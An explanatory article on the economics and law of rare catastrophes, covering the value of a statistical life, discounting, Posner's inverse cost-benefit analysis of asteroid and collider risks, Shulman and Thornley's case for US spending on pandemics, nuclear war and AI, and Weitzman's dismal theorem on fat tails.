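# The law and economics of rare catastrophes and of underinvestment in preventing them

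## Rare catastrophes and the basic tools for valuing prevention

Economists who study catastrophic risk ask how much a society should spend now to prevent something that will probably not happen. A catastrophic risk is a hazard with a low yearly probability and losses far beyond those of ordinary accidents. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, name nuclear and biological terrorism, "mega-viruses" and climate change. Other writers add nuclear war, reactor accidents, asteroid impacts and failures of new technologies such as advanced AI. In most years none of these does great harm, so spending on prevention tends to look wasted afterwards, even when it was justified. The law matters because the people who create such a hazard, or could reduce it, often bear only a small part of the loss. Courts and insurers can shift some of that loss back onto them, and regulators can require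 precautions in advance.

### How large a loss counts

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, included only risks whose worst case could end advanced civilisation, all of humanity or life on Earth. Earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics fell short, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because they would need decades of further scientific advance. That left asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism.

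Posner soon relaxed the standard. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and uses a toll of 250,000 deaths. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, adds the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, arguing that an event can cause enormous losses without a huge death toll.

Later definitions differ even more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people, which no event in history has done. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers only the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first definition requires about 100 million times as many victims as the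 second. The definitions serve different purposes, since a law that required reporting only after billions of deaths would be useless. But "a 1% chance of catastrophe" means very little without a stated threshold.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. In Posner's simple example, a tsunami that kills 250,000 people and occurs once a century on average has an expected loss of 2,500 deaths a year, which can be compared with the yearly cost of protection. Posner judged that warning sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons in recognising the signs of a tsunami would probably be worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it was worth.

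Small yearly probabilities also add up. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33% a year, which is almost 10% over thirty years.

Expected annual loss can differ greatly from the loss in a typical year. Parson reports that asteroids account for an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest impacts, although almost every year has no deaths. Similarly, 2,500 deaths every year and 250,000 deaths once a century have the same expected annual loss. A society that dreads the single huge event more is risk-averse and would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

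### Putting a money value on a risk of death

Economists compare lives with costs by starting from willingness to pay, the most a person or society would give up for a given reduction in risk. From this they derive the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total many people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average.

Suppose 1 million people would each pay $10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 1 million. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one person lives who would otherwise have died. The VSL is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's $10 by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

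$10 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = $10 million

The VSL is closer to an exchange rate between money and small risks than to a price these people have put on their own lives. The rate doesn't hold when the risks are large, and few of them would accept certain death for $10 million. Parson puts the usual limit at a probability of around 1 in 1,000, below which the rate stays roughly constant.

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or from their behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mostly on wages, while European agencies lean towards surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The choice of VSL within that range can more than double the estimated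 value of a measure.

A single value per life also ignores how many years each victim had left, which matters when one hazard kills mostly the old and another kills everyone. Some analysts therefore value years of life instead. Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reports that the economist W. Kip Viscusi's latest estimate from US labour markets is $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3% interest rate. US researchers assessing medical treatments often cite a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life, less than a tenth of that. Shulman and Thornley object that the medical figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s.

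Governments don't have to use any of these numbers. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of health gains when it sets air pollution limits. If an agency still counts industry's costs in dollars, it can no longer compare them with health gains in the same unit.

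### Discounting

Prevention costs money now and often pays off later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are scaled down to compare them with present ones. A benefit B that arrives in t years has, at a rate r, a present value of:

B ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose the measure saves the example's $10 million life ten years from now. The benefit is worth about $7.4 million today at a 3% discount rate and about $5.1 million at 7%. The choice of rate therefore changes the value by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the choice of VSL can change it. The rate matters far more over a century, when the same $10 million shrinks to about $520,000 at 3% and to less than $12,000 at 7%.

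A rare event can still happen soon. A once-a-century tsunami could come next year, so a warning system reduces expected losses as soon as it is working, and discounting only slightly reduces the value of those early benefits. The discount rate matters most for hazards that build up slowly, climate change above all.

The two standard reasons to discount future benefits are that money spent on prevention could have earned a return elsewhere and that people generally prefer benefits sooner. Neither reason yields one obvious rate, and official rates have changed considerably. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations, first recommended 10% and then, from 1992, 7% (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Under its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, agencies calculate results at both 3% and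 7%. The OMB lowered the rate to 2% in November 2023 (Columbia Law School, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*), but in early 2025 it rescinded that revision and restored the 2003 version.

Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the OMB, had doubts about going so low. The draft's 1.7% rested partly on years in which monetary policy deliberately held interest rates down, and Cordes suggested something like 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives. The British government builds its rate from parts instead of reading it off a market:

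discount rate = pure time preference + (weight on growth × growth rate) = 1.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Pure time preference is the preference for having benefits sooner simply because they are sooner. The second term reflects the assumption that people in the future will be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. This assumption is reasonable when valuing a road or a bridge, but less reasonable when valuing the prevention of a catastrophe that would leave people in the future much poorer.

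### Total and marginal benefit

A programme's total benefit is everything it achieves, and its marginal benefit is what the next unit of spending adds. The marginal benefit determines how much to spend.

Suppose a flood would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Levees that cost $50 million a year would cut the chance to 0.8%, which is worth $200 million a year. Spending another $50 million a year would cut it to 0.76%, which is worth only $40 million more. Together the two stages cost $100 million a year and are worth $240 million, so they pass a test that compares total benefits with total costs. But the second stage loses $10 million a year, so a sensible government would build only the first.

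The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let E be spending, L the loss, and P(E) the probability of the event at that level of spending. Society wants the smallest sum of prevention costs and expected losses, E + P(E) × L. It reaches that point when one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Parson works through the case in which each 1% increase in spending cuts the probability by about a%. The best level of spending is then:

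E = a × P × L

Spending should equal the remaining expected loss only if a is 1. If spending reduces the risk only weakly, say with a at 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of that loss. This is Parson's main technical complaint against Posner, who compared budgets with total expected losses to judge whether current spending made sense. Parson allows that this comparison can still show whether spending is too high or too low when the two numbers are very far apart.

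### Who gains from prevention

Nobody may be willing to pay for a measure even if it passes the marginal test. This can happen when there is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses pays for its own filters and airlocks, but if a virus escapes, most of the victims will be people outside the laboratory, so a laboratory that considers only its own budget will spend too little on containment.

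A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so voluntary payments tend to fund too little of it. Telescopes that search for dangerous asteroids are a clear example. If astronomers find an object early enough for someone to deflect it, every country on its possible path is safer, including those that contributed nothing. Each government therefore has some reason to wait for another to build the telescope.

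### Known odds and unknown odds

All of these calculations require a probability. Scientists can estimate one for asteroids by tracking the objects that pass near the Earth and counting the craters that earlier ones left on the Earth and the Moon. Parson writes that asteroids are the only one of Posner's four hazards whose distribution of harms anyone can estimate objectively.

The particle accelerator is at the other extreme. The fear was that a collision might create an exotic form of matter that would convert everything around it. Most physicists thought this close to impossible, but two teams tried to put a ceiling on the probability, reasoning from the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon. A team at the European laboratory CERN arrived at 1 in 500 million a year. A team at Brookhaven, the American laboratory about to start the machine, arrived at 1 in 500,000, with alternative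 assumptions giving figures from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. The highest of these figures is ten million times the lowest, so the expected loss could be large or trivial depending on which one is used.

Economists often call the first situation risk and the second uncertainty, a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921. Most hazards that matter for policy fall somewhere between the two. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. They argue that such estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This works when a measure costs little for what it achieves, but it doesn't help with the accelerator, where different probabilities within the plausible range would lead to opposite decisions.

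### A test for underinvestment

Underinvestment means failing to take measures whose marginal benefit exceeds their marginal cost. A small budget doesn't prove underinvestment, even when the expected loss is huge. In Parson's limiting case, no available measure can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, so the best amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. In the opposite case, a cheap precaution removes the danger entirely, and any further spending is waste. Prevention also sometimes requires sacrifices that don't appear in a budget. For example, the only evident way to limit the accelerator risk was to restrict the research and forgo scientific findings.

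Showing underinvestment requires estimating what a specific measure costs and how far it lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley attempt this for the United States. They estimate that a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low VSL and a 7% discount rate, they value that reduction at $646 billion, and conclude that the country is "seriously underspending".

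The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the argument. They support it by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about our own and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement about how effective the measures are, not a measurement. They also apply the test to the package as a whole, which, as with the levees, could pass even if some of its parts would fail if tested separately.

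### Where the field came from

Posner's 2004 book gave the subject much of its present shape. Specialists already studied the individual hazards, but Posner put several of them into one cost-benefit framework and argued that governments were doing too little about each. Another review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and Technology, summed up the topic as events with "extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities". The Indian Ocean tsunami struck at the end of 2004, and Posner used it to explain the neglect in a March 2005 lecture. RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) quotes him as saying that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results. Parson found the case for more effort on each hazard persuasive, but thought that the common framework was thin and that the case rested mostly on arguments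 specific to each hazard.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein followed in 2007 with *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which treated both overreaction and neglect as dangers and argued for special precautions against catastrophic harm, while still considering what those precautions cost. By then economists were arguing about climate change. The Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government, had called for strong, early cuts in emissions, and William Nordhaus replied that its conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. Martin Weitzman then moved the dispute from the discount rate to the small chance of extreme warming, which under some assumptions about probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

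## Working out what prevention is worth

Even when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, an economist can work out how likely it would have to be for current spending to make sense. Posner calls this inverse cost-benefit analysis and explains it in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The usual calculation multiplies the probability P by the loss L to find the expected loss. Posner puts current spending C in place of the expected loss and solves for the probability:

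P = C ÷ L

If a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion, its spending implies a yearly probability of 1%. Posner compares this calculation to inferring a probability from an insurance premium. If independent estimates are much higher, the government may be spending too little.

### The asteroid calculation

In the mid-2000s NASA had a budget of more than $10 billion a year and spent about $4 million of it on mapping large asteroids, as Posner complained in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*. Posner assumed that an asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people, and valued each life at $2 million. That is less than the $7 million he used for Americans, because willingness to pay rises with income and most of the victims would be poorer. The loss and the implied probability are then:

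1.5 billion × $2 million = $3 quadrillion (3 million billion dollars)

$4 million ÷ $3 quadrillion = about 1 in 750 million a year

Parson rounds the second figure to 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year, roughly 3,000 times higher. Multiplying that probability by the loss from a strike gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year, the figure in Insurance Journal (2017), compared with spending of $4 million.

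Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk Posner gave about the book, gives different odds for this strike. It reports that Posner put them at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. Parson gives those odds for an asteroid ten kilometres across, so someone probably mixed up the two sizes. Even with those odds, the implied probability would be about 8 to 15 times too low.

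Posner also started from what people will pay. Labour-market studies suggested that an American would give up about $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Another article in Reason puts a person's yearly risk of dying in a civilisation-threatening strike at 1 in 2 million, a twentieth as large. At the same rate, avoiding that risk is worth $3.50 a year per person, or about $1 billion a year for the whole country.

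The result is different for the ten-kilometre asteroid, which would kill everyone, about 6 billion people at the time. Posner doubled that number to account for people who would never be born, but he valued each life at only $50,000, so the total loss was $600 trillion. Dividing current spending of $4 million by that loss gives odds of about 1 in 150 million. This is fairly close to the real odds, so current spending looked roughly adequate.

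Something is wrong with these figures, because they imply that the extinction of humanity would cost a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of humanity.

### The hundredfold cut in the value of a life

The cause is that Posner divides the value of a statistical life (VSL) by 100 when the probability of death falls below 1 in a million. The probability is below that threshold for the ten-kilometre strike but not for the two-kilometre strike. The Harvard Crimson called this rule "perhaps Posner's most perplexing point".

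Willingness to pay falls as a risk shrinks. A person who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk would pay $7 to avoid a 1 in 1 million risk. Posner's rule also reduces the payment per unit of risk, so the same person would pay less than one cent, instead of 70 cents, to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk.

Posner gave three reasons for the rule, and Parson found none of them "remotely persuasive":

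- **Missing evidence.** Most studies of the VSL cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so they may not hold for much smaller ones. Parson replies that researchers could hardly measure payments of a few dollars or less, and that a lack of studies is no evidence for a cut of any size.
- **Inattention.** People tend to ignore tiny risks. Parson answers that they also overestimate tiny risks when the hazard is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, which describes most catastrophes.
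- **Analogy with large risks.** The rate at which people trade money for safety changes when risks are large, so it might change again when they are very small. In the standard models, however, nothing makes the rate fall again once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

Dropping the rule strengthens the case for asteroid defence. The loss from the ten-kilometre strike rises a hundredfold to $60 quadrillion, and the implied probability falls to 1 in 15 billion. Parson notes that Posner used the reduced value only as a lower bound, and still concluded that more protection was needed against both asteroids and colliders.

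### Totals and margins

Parson's more serious objection is that the inverse method compares totals rather than margins. Posner conceded part of this and called the result "just a clue". In his own example, the government spends $1 billion on preventing a disaster with an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If that spending has already cut the expected cost to $500 million, spending another $1 billion to remove the rest would be a mistake, even though the original $1 billion looks far too low.

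Parson's rule for the best budget, E = a × P × L, shows how far off the method can be. The rule assumes that spending lowers the probability according to

P(E) = k × E^(−a)

Here E is spending, k sets the scale of the risk and a measures how well spending works. At the best budget, one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

a × k × E^(−a−1) × L = 1

Multiplying both sides by E shows that the best ratio of spending to loss, E ÷ L, is a × P. Posner's method compares that ratio with P alone, so it is exact only when a equals 1. P is also the probability that remains after current spending has had its effect. Posner gave a single estimate of the probability of each hazard and did not say how much current efforts had already reduced it.

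This objection doesn't justify the asteroid budget of 2004. The ratio of spending to loss was about 1/3,000 of the probability, so $4 million was the right amount only if a was also about 1/3,000. In that case, doubling the budget would have cut the risk by roughly 0.02%. That is hard to believe, because by Posner's account the search might not have finished for another decade. The best argument for such a low figure is that a telescope can't stop an asteroid, and Parson noted that nobody was then spending anything on ways to deflect one. But that is also an argument for spending on deflection. Still, as Parson pointed out, the calculation couldn't show what governments should do or how much they should spend.

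Governments have since done a good deal more. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroids to test the economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on AI risk. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first gave it little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts US spending at less than $2 billion for 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million for 2025. The European Space Agency has spent about $398 million on Hera, a follow-up mission launched in 2024.

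Repeating Posner's division with the 2025 budget of $300 million a year, and still assuming a loss of $3 quadrillion, gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 10 million. Chevalier uses a newer estimate of 1 in 700,000 a year for an asteroid that could collapse civilisation. The gap between the implied and estimated probabilities has therefore shrunk from a factor of 3,000 to about 14. The budget would now be right if a were about 0.07, meaning that doubling the budget would cut the risk by about 5%. That value of a is low but no longer absurd, and deciding whether the budget is right would take an engineering estimate of how far extra spending would reduce the risk.

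Chevalier instead calculates how much a life would have to be worth to justify what the United States has spent on asteroid defence. Without any defence, an American's yearly risk of being killed by an asteroid is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that the work so far has halved that risk, which would save about 4,000 expected American lives over ten years for about $3 billion. That comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark. Parson's objection applies here too, because this figure is an average. It equals the cost of saving the next life only if each extra dollar works as well as the last, which Chevalier explicitly assumes.

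The spending figure can also be too narrow. Posner divided the $2 billion a year that the US spent on biodefence by the $1 quadrillion cost of an attack that kills 100 million Americans, and got an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such attacks, and guessed that counting them would raise the probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The objection is sound, but the guess is high, because on Posner's loss figure it requires between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year of spending that protects against bioterrorism.

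Such corrections make a large difference for abrupt climate change. Posner's book gave an implied probability of 1 in 388,000 a year, far below any serious estimate, but Parson found that an arithmetic error had made it ten times too small. When he also counted spending on energy technology and moved the damage a few decades into the future, the figure rose to about 1 in 10,000. That is within the range Parson thought realistic, so existing spending might have been about right.

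### The collider

Posner's other well-known example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some feared might turn the Earth into exotic matter. The inverse method is little help here because almost nobody spends money on preventing the accident. If spending is zero, the implied probability is zero, whatever the true danger. Posner therefore used an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

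The collider cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run for ten years. Posner made what he called a "wild guess" that its research was worth $250 million a year. He valued the end of the world at a loss of $600 trillion, as he had for the large asteroid, and put the probability of the accident at 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year. At a 3% discount rate, the collider is worth about $424 million more than it costs if one ignores the risk of an accident. The expected losses have a present value of about $512 million, so including them turns the gain into a loss of about $88 million. Parson, using rounder numbers, puts the loss at $100 million.

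A small change in the inputs can reverse the conclusion, because Posner's guess of 1 in 10 million a year is only slightly above the probability at which the collider breaks even, about 1 in 12 million. Parson changed several inputs within a plausible range, and the first four rows below follow his cases. The last two use the same arithmetic with other figures from his review.

| Benefits per year | Yearly probability of disaster | Value of a life | Net value over ten years |
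| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $250 million | ignored | – | +$424 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | −$88 million |
| $200 million | ignored | – | −$3 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | +$413 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 500 million | $5 million | −$600 million |
| $250 million | 1 in 500,000 | $50,000 | −$9.8 billion |

If the research is worth a fifth less than Posner guessed, the collider fails the cost-benefit test even with no risk of catastrophe. At the CERN team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million, it passes easily, but it fails again if that bound is combined with an ordinary value of a statistical life. Posner interpolated his own probability between the CERN figure and a Brookhaven draft's figure of 1 in 5 million, which the Brookhaven team later revised to 1 in 500,000. All of these figures are upper bounds, not best guesses, and later theoretical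 work strengthened the case that the accident is impossible.

Posner thought the benefits might be close to zero, since the experiments would mostly satisfy scientists' curiosity about the early universe, and he doubted that taxpayers should fund them. Parson saw some merit in making people ask what such research is worth and in affirming that the public has a say when it bears the risk. But he expected people to decide based on how much they valued caution or the pursuit of knowledge, and then choose numbers to support the decision.

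### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley name a set of measures, price it and estimate how far it would reduce the risk, all steps that Posner's method leaves out. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms-control diplomacy, research on AI safety and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. The costs they list come to $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion.

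The calculation starts from their assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade. Their threshold is 5 billion deaths in a world of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The benefit then follows in three steps:

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million Americans = about 181,500 expected lives saved

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

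$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The figure in the first line is 181,500 because each person's risk reduction is rounded down to 0.055 points. The last line uses a 7% discount rate and assumes that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, while the government pays all the costs at the start. Under those assumptions, the package is worth 1.6 times its cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the package costs.

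The break-even effect is 0.1 × 400 ÷ 646, or about 0.062 percentage points. The package pays for itself if it prevents a global catastrophe in at least one of every 1,600 or so possible versions of the decade. These are deliberately cautious assumptions. The ones Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic give a ratio above 20:

| | Cautious case | Central case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
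| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the package | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Value ÷ cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

The value rises about twelvefold from one case to the other. The higher VSL accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 5 comes from assuming that the measures work five times as well.

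### How well the inputs hold up

The risk figures come largely from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020) and a related interview, he put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

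These are one person's judgements, and the three numbers don't measure the same thing. The figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's potential. The nuclear figure is for any full-scale war, and counting it in full assumes that every such war would kill 5 billion people. The death toll would depend on how badly smoke from burning cities damaged harvests, which scientists dispute. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than the estimate cited in the paper, though still with billions of deaths. The paper also puts the risk of nuclear war this century at around 3%, which is lower than Ord's figure.

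But the baseline risk isn't used in the three-line calculation that leads to $646 billion. It affects only whether a cut of 0.1 percentage points is believable. To break even, the package has to remove about a thirtieth of the risk if the risk this decade is 1.85%, but a third if the true risk is ten times smaller, which is a lot to expect from vaccines, treaties and research grants.

The result therefore depends mostly on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which Shulman and Thornley assert without measuring. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. If the package cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $65 billion on their cautious assumptions. Even with the central VSL and discount rate, it would be worth about $160 billion, well below its cost.

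An analyst also cannot work out the combined benefit of several measures by adding up what each would achieve alone. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of escape would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and so would an early-warning network that halves the chance of catastrophe after an escape. Together they would cut it by only 0.75 points, because the second measure has less risk left to reduce.

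The measures in the package also differ widely. Those against biological threats account for about 94% of the listed costs. AI gets at most $10 billion, although it makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would break even if it cut the overall risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. The pandemic measures would have to cut it by far more, although Shulman and Thornley argue that their benefits against outbreaks the size of COVID-19 would alone justify their cost.

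Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from studies of people who face separate risks. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects family, colleagues and country to survive an accident. Applying the same figure to a catastrophe assumes that the loss of everyone together equals the sum of the individual losses. This differs from Posner's problem with tiny probabilities, which does not arise here because a cut in risk of 0.055 percentage points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year for each American, within the range that VSL studies cover.

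This assumption could err in either direction. Shulman and Thornley think the true value is higher, because official bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended a higher VSL for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would presumably be worse still. Chevalier reads the small asteroid budgets as a possible sign that people value avoiding extinction less than the sum of individual lives, but allows that they may just be bad at judging low probabilities.

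The result also depends on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion in the cautious case, barely more than it costs. At the $50,000 that medical researchers often cite, it is worth about $206 billion, less than it costs, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

### Whether to count future generations

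None of these figures include the many people who might live later if humanity survives. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with how the distant future goes, often consider those future lives the main reason to prevent extinction. In the best-known form of the argument, the future could contain an enormous number of people, their lives would probably be good, and a world with more good lives is better. If so, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.

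Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but reject it as a basis for government policy. Many citizens don't accept its premise. Even for those who do, the argument goes too far, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To afford this, the government would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

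Shulman and Thornley also think that little would be lost if governments funded only measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The measures that reduce the risk of extinction most cheaply, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass because they would save people alive now. Further measures would cost more, and there would be less risk left to remove. The main exception is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, but Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

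When Shulman and Thornley posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord disagreed that longtermism must demand too much sacrifice. He argued that people can believe everyone matters equally and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up for foreigners, and that the same limits can apply to sacrifices for people born later. He added that some reasons to avoid extinction concern the past, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 earlier generations. His own proposal was also modest. The world spends less than 0.001% of its income on protecting itself from existential risks, and Ord wanted at least a hundred times as much, with 1% as a possible long-term goal.

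The reply to Ord conceded that other longtermist arguments don't go too far, but held that they give a government no way to decide how much spending $1 billion must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Cost-benefit analysis does provide such a threshold, even if its inputs are uncertain. Ord shows that longtermists can accept limits on sacrifice, but he doesn't show where a finance ministry should set them. Posner gave future people some weight by doubling the death toll, but Ord's principles are equally consistent with multiplying it by ten.

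## When extreme outcomes dominate the calculation

The calculations so far gave each catastrophe one size and one probability. But most hazards can cause losses of many sizes, and the expected loss is an average over all of them. For some hazards, that average depends mostly on events so large and rare that nobody has ever seen one.

### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is

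x^(−a), for any x of at least 1

Here a is the tail exponent, which has nothing to do with the a in Parson's budget rule. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Suppose also that losses stop at a cap, M, because a disaster can't destroy more than there is. The average loss is then 1 plus the area under x^(−a) between 1 and M:

| Tail exponent | Average loss | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
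| 2 | 2 − 1/M | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 + ln M | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 2√M − 1 | 62 | 1,999 |

With an exponent of 2, the cap hardly affects the average. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is 32 times higher under the second cap than under the first, so an analyst who doesn't know which cap to use can't say what prevention is worth.

Past experience is little help in that case. With an exponent of 0.5 and a cap of 1 million, only one loss in 1,000 reaches the cap, but those losses account for half of the average. A record of 100 past losses has about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

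As losses get larger, their probability falls much faster in a thin-tailed distribution than under a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum loss of 1, the average loss is 2 and the chance of a loss above 100 is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of exceeding x is instead e^(−(x−1)), the average loss is still 2, but the chance of a loss above 100 is about 1 in 10^43.

Economists don't all define "fat-tailed" the same way. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reserve the term for distributions that eventually behave like x^(−a). The economist Martin Weitzman also included the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The log-normal's tail is thinner than x^(−a) but fatter than the exponential tail above.

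### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that limited data alone can produce a fat tail. He combined this with a standard assumption about how much people value consumption when they are poor, and called the result the dismal theorem.

The model has two periods, now and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is set at 1, and future consumption, C, is uncertain. Marginal utility is the extra well-being that one more unit of consumption brings. In the simplest version it equals C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman took η to be about 2. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of today's level.

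The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. People stay averse to risk however poor they become, so marginal utility grows without limit as consumption nears zero.
2. The logarithm of future consumption equals a known average plus a random shock multiplied by a scale, s, that nobody knows.
3. Before looking at any data, the forecaster gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k), which never quite rules out a very large s.
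4. The forecaster has a finite number of observations, n.

If the forecaster knew s and the shocks followed a bell curve, the forecast would have a thin tail. Without knowing s, the forecaster has to average over all its possible values, and the large ones stretch the tail. The probability of a very large fall in the logarithm of consumption, y, then shrinks only about as fast as y^(−(n+k)). Marginal utility, meanwhile, grows as e^(ηy). Expected marginal utility adds up the products of the two:

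e^(ηy) × y^(−(n+k))

The exponential term eventually dominates, however much data there is. If η is 2 and n + k is 10, the product shrinks until y reaches 5, where consumption is about 0.7% of today's level, and then grows without limit. More data moves this turning point further out. If n + k is 50, it comes at about a hundred-billionth of today's consumption.

The expected marginal utility of future consumption determines how much people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of it. Because expected marginal utility is infinite, so is the amount they would give up, at any ordinary discount rate. But the infinity comes entirely from scenarios in which people live on a tiny fraction of what they have now, where it is hard to say what consumption means.

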